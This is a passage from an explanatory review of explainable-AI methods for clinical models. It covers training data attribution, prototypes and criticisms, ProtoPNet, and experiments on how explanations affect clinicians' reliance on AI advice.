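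This is a better test than removing one document, since a random subset changes the model much more. It is also expensive and noisy, because two models trained on the same subset can differ by chance. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that chance differences lower the measured correlation from ρ to

ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

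where R is the number of models trained per subset and λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the data. For a typical test case, λ was 3.43 for an image network and 0.39 for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. With the usual five models per subset, even a perfect method would therefore score about 0.77 on the image network and 0.96 on GPT-2. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and correct for it. They can also reproduce the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs.

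Researchers have now applied this test to several methods on small language models. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and used 400 retrained models to check attributions for 50 test passages. Its scores for three methods, including MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom evaluated in 2025, were comparable to the published ones. This makes the published results more credible, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and repeating the test on a leading model would require hundreds of training runs.

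A high score also doesn't show how documents affect a prediction together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with four groups of documents. Suppose a model answers correctly only if its training data include group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. Removing any single group changes nothing. Removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the answer wrong, while removing groups 1 and 3 does not. The four groups play equivalent roles, so they should receive equal scores, but adding up equal scores predicts the same result for both removals. Medical text contains a lot of this redundancy because many documents state the same fact.

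Resemblance and influence are also easy to confuse when tracing a language model's answer to a source. *DataDignity* (2026) describes a system for finding the document behind an answer. The researchers trained the model further on a known collection of documents, then counted how often a correct source appeared among the system's top ten results. This is a sensible test for someone who wants to check a claim against its source. But the system learns to match answers with documents, and finding a document that contains the answer doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without it.

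*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explicitly aims to find causal influence, not overlapping wording. The researchers checked their method by removing the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked training samples, at most 0.6% of the data, and retraining the model from scratch. They could do this for only four generated texts, too few to show how reliable the method would be on others.

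### Showing one patient another patient's record

A similar or influential case is another patient's medical record, and removing the name may not be enough to protect that patient's privacy. Feature scores avoid this problem because they describe only the patient whose prediction is being explained.

Suppose a display shows a past patient's age in years, sex, month of admission and home district. With 90 ages, two sexes, 12 months and 50 districts, there are 108,000 possible combinations. If all combinations were equally likely, about 83% of a hospital's 20,000 patients would share theirs with no other patient. A neighbour who knew these four facts about one of them could pick out the record and read the diagnosis.

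Influential examples probably pose a greater privacy risk than similar ones, because outliers tend to have more influence and unusual patients are easier to recognise. The four children in the readmission data were informative because they were unusual, which would also make them easy to identify. Stating that a named person's record influenced the model reveals that the hospital treated them, even without other details.

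If the hospital showed only the past patient's sex and age by decade, each combination would cover about 1,100 patients, but the doctor could no longer judge whether the past patient was comparable. A summary such as "four of the five most similar patients deteriorated" reveals less than showing the five records separately. But if all five deteriorated, anyone who knows that a particular person is in the group also learns that person's outcome. A user who can enter invented patients and see which cases come back could also work out individual records step by step, so the hospital would need to limit such queries.

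The privacy risk of showing training examples depends on who sees them. A doctor may already have permission to read the records of her own hospital's patients, but a commercial model trained elsewhere could show her the records of strangers. Influential examples seem best suited to developers who are already authorised to access the training data and want to find faulty records. If a patient asks the hospital to delete a record, removing it from the display is not enough, because the record still affects the model's parameters until someone retrains the model or adjusts it to remove that effect.

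## Prototypes and criticisms

Prototypes and criticisms summarise a whole data set or class, whereas a search for similar or influential cases usually starts from the prediction for one patient. A prototype is an example that represents many others, and a criticism is an example that the chosen prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that people need criticisms as well as prototypes to understand complex data.

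Suppose a hospital wants to show new doctors what its pneumonia patients are like. It might choose two prototypes, a 70-year-old and a 45-year-old, both with a cough and a fever. A doctor who saw only these two might expect every pneumonia patient to have a fever. Adding a criticism, such as a 90-year-old who arrived confused and had no fever, would correct that impression.

### Other meanings of "critical example"

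The phrase "critical example" can mean a criticism, an influential example or a case near the decision boundary. Some authors use "criticism" for a case that the model predicts badly. Finding each kind of example requires a different calculation.

| Meaning | Example from the triage department | What the software compares |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | A patient unlike any of the prototypes | The data and the prototypes |
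| Influential example | A past patient whose removal from the training data would change a prediction more than most | The model with and without that patient |
| Boundary case | A patient who scores 0.40, the closest score to the threshold of 0.50 | The score and the threshold |
| Badly predicted case | A patient who scores 0.10 and then deteriorates | The prediction and the outcome |

One patient can fit several of these descriptions. *MARGIN* (2017) proposes another way to select criticisms and notes that they often include boundary cases and outliers.

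The last meaning causes the most confusion. Markus and colleagues define prototypes as cases that the model predicts well and criticisms as cases that it predicts badly, and they cite Kim and colleagues' method as an example. But that method's criticisms are patients unlike the prototypes, a different set from the patients the model predicts badly. The model makes a bad prediction for a 40-year-old with normal oxygen who deteriorates, but he may resemble hundreds of other patients. A 100-year-old with an oxygen saturation of 70% may be unlike any prototype, but if she deteriorates, her score of 0.80 was a good prediction.

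Other papers blur the two in a similar way. *SAMOSA* (2025) describes criticisms as samples that don't fit "the model" well, and Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, describe them as examples that either the model or the prototypes capture badly. The confusion probably comes from Bayesian model criticism, the statistical approach that inspired Kim and colleagues, in which a statistician looks for observations that a model of the data fails to describe. In Kim and colleagues' method, the prototypes take the place of that model, and the method doesn't need a predictive model.

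*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy and colleagues, 2017) gives each prototype a weight for its importance and defines criticisms as the prototypes with the lowest weights. Because definitions differ, a hospital that displays "criticisms" needs to say which one it uses.

### How MMD-critic chooses examples

Kim and colleagues' method, MMD-critic, looks for a small set of prototypes whose distribution is close to that of the full data. It measures the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This depends on a kernel k, a function that gives two identical cases a similarity of 1 and two very different cases a similarity near 0. For n cases x and m prototypes z,

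MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between the cases, which doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. The second lowers the discrepancy when prototypes resemble many cases, and the third raises it when prototypes resemble each other. The software starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that lowers the discrepancy most.

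It then chooses criticisms with the witness function, which is a case's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

A large positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent cases like x, and a large negative value means that they overrepresent such cases. The software picks the non-prototype cases with the largest absolute values.

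Suppose four patients waited 0, 1, 2 and 10 days before coming to hospital. The kernel is exp(−d²), where d is the difference in days between two patients' waits, and the software may choose one prototype.

| Days waited | Average similarity to the data | MMD² if chosen as the prototype | Similarity to the chosen prototype | Witness function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
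| 1 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 1 | Left out |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.25 |

Choosing the patient who waited one day gives the lowest discrepancy, so that patient becomes the prototype. Among the other three, the patient who waited ten days has the largest witness value and becomes the criticism.

When the software chooses several criticisms, it adds a diversity term, log det K, where K is the table of similarities between them. For two criticisms with similarity s, this term equals log(1 − s²). It is zero when s is 0 and falls without limit as s approaches 1, so the software avoids choosing criticisms that are nearly the same.

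Whether a patient counts as a prototype or a criticism depends on these settings as well as on the data. If the software is allowed two prototypes, it adds the patient who waited ten days, which lowers the discrepancy to 0.16. The remaining patients, who waited 0 and 2 days, then each have a witness value of 0.16. If the developer asks for a criticism, the software returns one of them, although neither is unusual.

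The choice of prototype also depends on the units. If the hospital records the same waits in hours and keeps the same kernel, no two patients count as similar. All four then give a discrepancy of 0.75, so the method has no basis for choosing between them.

Using the absolute value can also make the software choose a copy of the prototype as a criticism. Suppose a fifth patient also waited exactly one day. The software would still choose a patient at one day as the prototype, but the other one would have a witness value of −0.45, compared with 0.20 for the patient at ten days. The other one would become the criticism because its absolute value is larger. This happens because a single prototype greatly overrepresents its own surroundings. With more prototypes, each has less weight and the effect shrinks. Developers could also avoid it by using only positive values.

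Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the kernel, adding prototypes one at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of their objective, a rearranged form of the discrepancy. These conditions are severe. One limits the similarity between any two cases to roughly 1/n³, where n is the number of cases, according to *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Jitkrittum's (2017) journal-club slides about the paper. With 1,000 patients, that is about one in a billion, so the proof covers only data in which practically no patient resembles another. The search may still work well on other data, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

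### A pilot with four participants

Kim and colleagues tested whether criticisms help people by asking participants to sort pictures of animals. Each question showed six groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new picture to assign to one of them. Every participant worked under four conditions.

| Pictures shown for each group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
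|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Random pictures | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| All pictures, 100 per species | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |

The first three conditions used the same number of pictures, so the advantage over random pictures didn't come from seeing more of them. Participants were faster with prototypes alone, which suggests that criticisms take some effort to use.

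The pilot had only four participants, all men. (One of Kim's slides, which Jitkrittum reproduces, lists three.) Each answered 18 scored questions. If these were evenly divided between the conditions, each average is based on about 18 answers, and the gap between 87.5% and 75% is only two or three answers. The result is compatible with criticisms having no effect. The evidence for prototypes over random pictures is somewhat stronger, but still weak.

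One NIPS reviewer of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another thought the method simply selected outliers and objected that the paper didn't compare it with existing ways of selecting them.

The second objection is only partly right. A lone outlier among 1,000 patients has a witness value of 0.001, while 50 near-identical patients who resemble no prototype have values of 0.05 each. MMD-critic would therefore choose someone from that group first, which is probably what a hospital would want. But the pilot doesn't show whether this choice helps people more than a list of outliers would.

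Kim and colleagues called their results preliminary and planned a larger study. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger test of prototypes, though not of criticisms. Two groups of 25 people watched a program drive a car in a racing game. One group saw prototypes of the situations behind its decisions, and the other saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate the program's failures without raising their reported confidence. This is encouraging, since an explanation that only made people more confident would be dangerous. However, the study didn't compare prototypes with other examples, so it can't show that prototypes are better.

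Tests without people are also limited. Kim and colleagues classified handwritten digits by their nearest prototype and found that MMD-critic's prototypes worked about as well as those from other methods, or better. *MARGIN* tested criticisms by training a classifier on them alone, since criticisms should be the least useful examples for learning. Its criticisms led to more errors than MMD-critic's. This may show that they were more unusual, but it does not show that a person would learn more from them.

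### Summarising data and explaining a model

MMD-critic can run on patient records before anyone has trained a model. Its output then describes the hospital's patients, not how a model treats them. Readers can easily miss this distinction. Bodria and colleagues ran the method on photographs of aeroplanes and found many planes on white backgrounds among the criticisms. This result shows only that white backgrounds are unusual in the photographs, but they concluded that the sky is important for the class. To find out whether a classifier relies on the sky, someone would have to replace the sky and run the classifier again.

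Developers can make the choice of prototypes and criticisms reflect the model by using its internal values to measure how similar examples are. Xplique, a software library for explanations, can run MMD-critic on the values in a network's hidden layer. A 95-year-old with very low oxygen might be a criticism when MMD-critic runs on the raw records, but in the triage network's last hidden layer she is as typical as any other patient over 65 with low oxygen.

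Such prototypes show which patients the model represents alike, but not how it uses the representation to reach a score. They also depend on the choice of layer. Kim and colleagues measured the similarity of their animal pictures with 2,048 numbers per picture from an existing image network, so their prototypes, too, reflected both the pictures and the network.

Stock and Cisse applied prototypes and criticisms to a trained classifier's categories to look for biases it had learned, and also used adversarial examples. An image that changes class after a tiny alteration lies close to the decision boundary, so a "criticism" found with adversarial examples may be more like a boundary case than an example that the prototypes represent badly.

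Prototypes can also help to assess other explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) used MMD-critic to find typical images of a class, then measured how close human-made and software-generated counterfactuals were to those images. Here the prototypes serve as a standard of plausibility and don't need to explain the model.

### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses prototypes to make its predictions. Each prototype stands for part of a training image, such as a bird's beak, and the explanation takes the form "this part looks like that one". As Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues explain in *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of 53 papers on such networks, the model classifies an image in four steps:

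1. A convolutional network converts the image into a grid in which each cell is a list of numbers. In the version that *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 7 × 7 grid.
2. The model compares each prototype, which is also a list of numbers, with all 49 cells.
3. It keeps each prototype's highest similarity and discards the rest.
4. It multiplies these similarities by a set of weights for each class and adds them up. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

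Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes so that parts of an image lie close to the prototypes of its own class and far from those of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a real training image, so that the user can see it as a picture. The third adjusts the weights in the last step.

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) give an example with two kinds of penguin and five prototypes. They label the prototypes only to help the reader, because the network does not learn names for them.

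| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in image 1 | Similarity in image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Total for royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

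The model classifies image 1 as a royal penguin and image 2 as an emperor penguin. But if the display shows only the strongest match, the explanation for both images is "this looks like a royal penguin's beak", which is the wrong species for image 2.

The complete table would be faithful to the last two steps of the calculation, but it is too long for most users. A ProtoPNet trained on 200 bird species has ten prototypes for each, or 2,000 in all. Developers therefore show only a fixed number of top matches, which may leave out the prototypes that determined the result.

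Soria and colleagues propose listing enough similarities to guarantee the prediction. For image 1, the list only needs to state that the royal's beak scores 8, the emperor's beak 1 and the emperor's neck patch 3, and that no other prototype scores above 8. Even in the least favourable case, the royal total would be higher, at 120 against 96 for the emperor. Such a list works like an anchor with 100% precision, except that its conditions concern prototypes instead of input features. It also shows that the emperor's features were largely missing, which the strongest match alone doesn't. With 200 species, though, the list has to rule out 199 alternatives, so it can become long. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the approach to newer prototype networks that measure similarity in other ways.

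### The claim to be readable by design

According to Elhadri and colleagues, researchers consider ProtoPNet readable because its final step is a simple weighted sum, its predictions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two properties follow from the design, but the third depends on what the network learns.

The network that turns image parts into numbers is also still a black box. From a similarity of 8, a user can tell that two lists of numbers are close, but not whether the network matched the beak's colour, shape or texture. ProtoPNet therefore makes the last part of the calculation readable but leaves the comparison itself unexplained. This is more than a post-hoc heat map offers, because the displayed similarities determine the prediction. But a user will naturally assume that "looks like" refers to the same kind of similarity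 a person would see.

Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that ProtoPNet's similarity does not correspond to similarity in meaning, and that someone could exploit the difference. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues found that a prototype showing a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and even whole vehicles in other images. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck, and some for the red-breasted merganser showed only background. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a grebe by 25 degrees, one of its three closest prototypes was a piece of background from another species. These are selected examples, but participants in their user study also considered many of the prototypes unhelpful.

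Newer evaluations had similar results. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that ProtoPNet mostly learned low-level image features instead of object parts. Removing weak prototypes after training helped only slightly and didn't reliably get rid of those that showed background. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two examples in which a ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer responded mainly to areas outside the object.

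*Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a more extreme test, in which researchers gave a bird classifier prototypes taken from photographs of cars. The classifier could still classify birds, though less accurately, and one of its prototypes matched the colour orange in both birds and cars. The explanation "this bird looks like that car" accurately described the final calculation. A prototype network can therefore predict well with prototypes that make no sense to a person, so good accuracy is no evidence that its explanations are meaningful. Because the researchers chose the car prototypes deliberately, the test doesn't show that ordinary training produces such matches.

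### Testing prototypes on people

Kim, Meister and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with users in *HIVE* (2022). They also tested ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and two methods that produce heat maps. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. They used bird species and hid the names to keep participants from relying on what they already knew.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the answer they thought was right. The last column below covers images the model had classified correctly, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

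| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right answer chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions for every method, with ProtoPNet having the lowest rate at 53.6%. In the second task, they did better with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, than with either prototype network. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each method had its own display and prototype explanations take longer to read. The ProtoPNet studies lasted 13.6 minutes on average and the Grad-CAM studies 6.9.

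The full ProtoTree has 511 decision points, so the researchers had already simplified the prototype explanations by asking participants to judge only the last two on the path. People seemed to understand the general idea, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly. They more likely had trouble judging whether a prototype was present in the image.

Kim, Meister and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the image. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's own similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the researchers treated a negative rank correlation as a sign of agreement, presumably because the closest match has rank 1, and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12), but correlations of this size would not be significant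 with only about ten data points, so moderate agreement between people and ProtoPNet is still possible.

Participants were still willing to give up some accuracy for the explanations, even though these hadn't reliably helped them to recognise errors. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk task, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. None of them were bird experts, however, and an expert might notice a poor match that they missed.

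### Proposed repairs

Researchers have proposed many changes to ProtoPNet, most of which address one weakness at a time. Elhadri and colleagues list several of them.

| Weakness | Proposed repair | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Too many similar prototypes | ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes | Nobody knows the best number |
| One picture doesn't show which property matters | ProtoConcepts shows several pictures for each prototype | The user still has to guess what they have in common |
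| Colour, shape and texture are mixed together | LucidPPN separates colour from the other two | Shape and texture remain mixed |
| The heat map covers the wrong area | ProtoPFaith calculates Shapley values for the pixels | The scores depend on a reference, as with SHAP |
| Prototypes show shortcuts | ProtoPDebug lets people reject prototypes and discourages the network from relearning them | Mistaken feedback can make the model less accurate |

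Fixing how a prototype is located in an image can also expose a new problem. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tried a method that traces a prototype's match back to individual pixels, which should be more precise than stretching a coarse grid over the image. For one merganser prototype, the picture showed the back of the bird's head but the new map highlighted the beak, which made it less clear what the prototype represented.

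PIP-Net, a later network, was designed to learn prototypes that match human ideas of similarity. Its original evaluation checked whether the ten closest training images for each prototype showed the same part of an object. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* examined images beyond the closest ten and found the prototypes notably less consistent. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often come across PIP-Net prototypes that mix several concepts, and proposes a way to split them.

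The best argument for prototype networks is that people can inspect and correct them. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net that learned to classify skin lesions. One of its prototypes for harmless lesions was a coloured patch that appeared only in photographs of harmless lesions. A developer who saw this prototype could recognise the shortcut immediately. Because the prediction depends on the prototypes, removing this one would also change the model, which editing a post-hoc explanation would not do. In another PIP-Net, trained to detect ankle fractures, some prototypes corresponded to established fracture types.

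Finding the faulty prototypes takes work, however. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents a tool for editing such networks in real time. The researchers used a bird classifier trained on images with deliberately added patches and found that 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly showed the patches. A reviewer who looked at 50 random prototypes would have about a 40% chance of seeing none of the 27. Real shortcuts may also be harder to recognise than an artificial patch.

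After removing the obvious shortcuts, developers still need to find out what the remaining matches mean. They can ask a vision-language model to describe each prototype in words, but Elhadri and colleagues warn that the description may not reflect what the network uses. They suggest changing one property of the image and checking whether the prototype still matches. Suppose recolouring the beak in the first penguin image lowers its similarity to the royal's beak from 8 to 2. This would mean the network was relying mainly on colour. The royal total would fall from 115 to 55, only just above the emperor's 47.

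## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Doctors know far more about radiographs than the online participants in *HIVE* knew about birds, so they may be better at using an explanation to spot a wrong prediction. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians patient cases with a model's advice, varying the explanation and counting correct diagnoses. Some explanations raised accuracy when the advice was right, but several also made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

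### What a fair test needs

Overreliance means following a model's advice when that advice is wrong. An explanation can increase overreliance and still raise a clinician's overall accuracy.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 75% |
| Correct decisions if the model is right for 80 patients | 78 | 81 |
| Correct decisions if the model is right for 60 patients | 71 | 67 |

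This invented explanation makes doctors accept more of the model's advice, both right and wrong. That helps at a hospital where the model is right for 80 patients in 100, but does harm at one where it is right for only 60. A fair test needs both right and wrong advice, because an experiment that used only right advice would show an improvement from 85% to 95% and miss the harm.

A study of how explanations affect clinicians' decisions needs a group of clinicians who receive the same advice without an explanation. Otherwise the researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Adding a group that receives no advice shows whether the system as a whole helps.

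Finally, researchers have to measure accuracy separately from trust, because more trust only benefits patients when the AI's advice is correct. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and had varying effects in the other two. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, so the increases may not be real.

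One study in the review, by Naiseh and colleagues (2023), followed 41 doctors and pharmacists who made decisions about chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. If the study had used only a questionnaire about trust, the explanations could have seemed successful.

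### Marked regions and example images

In a 2022 online experiment, researchers gave participants advice from a fictional assistant called ChestAId, which they described as an AI tool with expert-level performance. A panel of radiologists had prepared the advice, so the researchers could control when it was wrong.

The analysis covered the decisions of 220 physicians in the United States, of whom 132 were radiologists and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each physician looked at eight chest radiographs, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice, randomly arranged. They first examined each image without help, then saw the advice and could accept, edit or reject it.

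One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's, with a note that ChestAId had found the two similar.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

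The boxes had a statistically significant advantage when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the researchers detected no difference between the two explanations, though they warn that they may have had too few such cases to find one. Whether the advice was right mattered far more than the form of the explanation. Accuracy was 69 percentage points lower with wrong advice in the box group and 59 points lower in the other group.

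Combining the two rows makes the boxes look less helpful. Physicians who saw them made the correct diagnosis in 75.7% of cases, about the same as if they had accepted every suggestion, since the advice was correct in 75.3%. Physicians who saw example images were correct less often than the advice they received, at 70.7% against 75.2%. Nobody recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show how well the physicians would have done alone.

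The boxes helped most on two of the eight cases. When the advice correctly identified a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with boxes made the diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with an example image. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. A rib fracture can be hard to find, and a box shows where to look, but an image of another patient's fracture doesn't. The boxes may therefore have helped mainly by directing physicians' attention, and they might have worked just as well if they had been labelled "look here", with no claim about the model's reasoning.

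ChestAId also displayed a confidence level between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, the boxes helped non-radiologists only if this confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was low. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers had drawn more precise boxes and chosen more typical example images for the high-confidence advice. The physicians may have responded to the quality of the explanation as well as to the confidence level.

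### Simple trust

The researchers calculated a measure they called simple trust to find out why the boxes had helped. It is roughly the physician's agreement with the advice divided by the seconds spent considering it. A physician who fully agrees after 10 seconds scores twice as high as one who fully agrees after 20. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong.

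They describe simple trust as "reliance without verification" and warn that boxes could increase overreliance. This is a reasonable worry, but speed alone can't establish it, because someone who agrees quickly may have checked quickly with the box showing where to look. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with boxes and 23 seconds on advice with example images, so the boxes would have scored higher on simple trust even if both groups had agreed with the advice equally often. Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong is more direct evidence of overreliance, and it was about the same in both groups.

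Physicians didn't rate either explanation as significantly more useful than the other. A hospital that chose between them by asking its doctors could therefore have missed the difference in accuracy.

Three features of the experiment limit what it can say about real explanations:

- **Radiologists made the explanations.** No model produced the advice, so the boxes and example images couldn't be faithful or unfaithful to one. The experiment tested how people respond to well-made displays, and a real heat map is often much less precise than a radiologist's box.
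- **The researchers compared the explanations only with each other.** Boxes may have improved on having no explanation, or example images may have made things worse.
- **The labels are debatable.** The researchers call the example images "global" explanations because they are supposed to show how the tool works in general. But the physicians saw one image, matched to one patient's radiograph, which is arguably a local explanation by similar case.

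Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists read radiographs and received advice, with or without annotations explaining it. The annotations significantly improved accuracy for the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) but not for the radiologists (p = 0.12). All the advice was correct, so the experiment couldn't detect overreliance.

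### Written reasons and heat maps

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that meets all three conditions for a fair test. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest radiographs but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 radiographs, each with a suggested finding such as pneumonia, and judged whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Of the 80 radiographs, 20 had only the suggestion, 20 also had a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 also had a written reason and 20 had both.

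The explanations came from a real network. Its text component was trained on sentences from radiology reports and received the suggested finding along with the network's description of the image. Like the bird system of Hendricks and colleagues, it therefore wrote a justification for a label the network had already chosen.

Over all the cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only a written reason than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

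The clinicians nevertheless liked the written reasons best on average and ranked heat maps last, below no explanation. They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text. Kayser and colleagues had told them that each condition used a different model, but the same network made all the predictions and was equally accurate in every condition.

Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was factually correct. Factual correctness is separate from faithfulness to the network, and a factually correct explanation can accompany a wrong diagnosis. For example, "there is an opacity in the right lower lung" may be true of the image, but the network may have suggested pneumonia when the opacity is a collapsed part of the lung.

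Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a comparatively accurate written explanation than when it came with none. A correct description of the scan apparently made the wrong conclusion more believable. Developers could therefore make overreliance worse if they improve the factual accuracy of explanations without improving the predictions.

Kayser and colleagues call an explanation "insightful" if it is accurate when the advice is right and poor when the advice is wrong. When explanations were insightful, showing text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. The researchers conclude that this combination is the most useful format.

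That conclusion is too generous, because a clinician can't restrict herself to insightful explanations without first knowing whether the advice is right. In the remaining cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination lowered it by 3.9, though the second drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Clinicians see both kinds of case, and no format did significantly better over the whole set. Kayser and colleagues also chose the cases to include a wide range of good and poor explanations, so a system in ordinary use might do better or worse.

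Participants also took longer when they had an explanation to read. They spent 36 seconds on a radiograph without one, 40 seconds with a heat map and 43 seconds with text or both. The few extra seconds would be worthwhile if decisions improved, but if decisions stay the same, they only add to the time needed for a long list of patients.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

The most favourable recent result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience diagnosed 20 real patients from short descriptions and scans, typing their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without assistance, and the other three saw different kinds of output from GPT-4, a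 language model now several generations old.

The first kind of output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, and the third gave step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The last column below covers cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no assistance | Wrong diagnosis accepted |
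|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. But GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step, and for 15 when it didn't. Radiologists adopted about nine in ten of its correct diagnoses, so the additional correct diagnosis could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

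Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had a significant benefit in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct (p = 0.016). They found no significant benefit when they used only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong. Radiologists were 94.0% accurate in those cases with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list of five. The second analysis doesn't refute the first, because leaving out cases reduced its power, but together they make the size of the benefit very uncertain.

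Spitzer and colleagues think that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong. The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this very well, because radiologists accepted 30.4% of them with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with little explanation. Reasoning did much better than a list of five possible diagnoses, with which radiologists accepted a wrong first diagnosis 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list may discourage people from thinking of other options. Some of the gap may also reflect which cases GPT-4 got wrong, since these differed between the groups.

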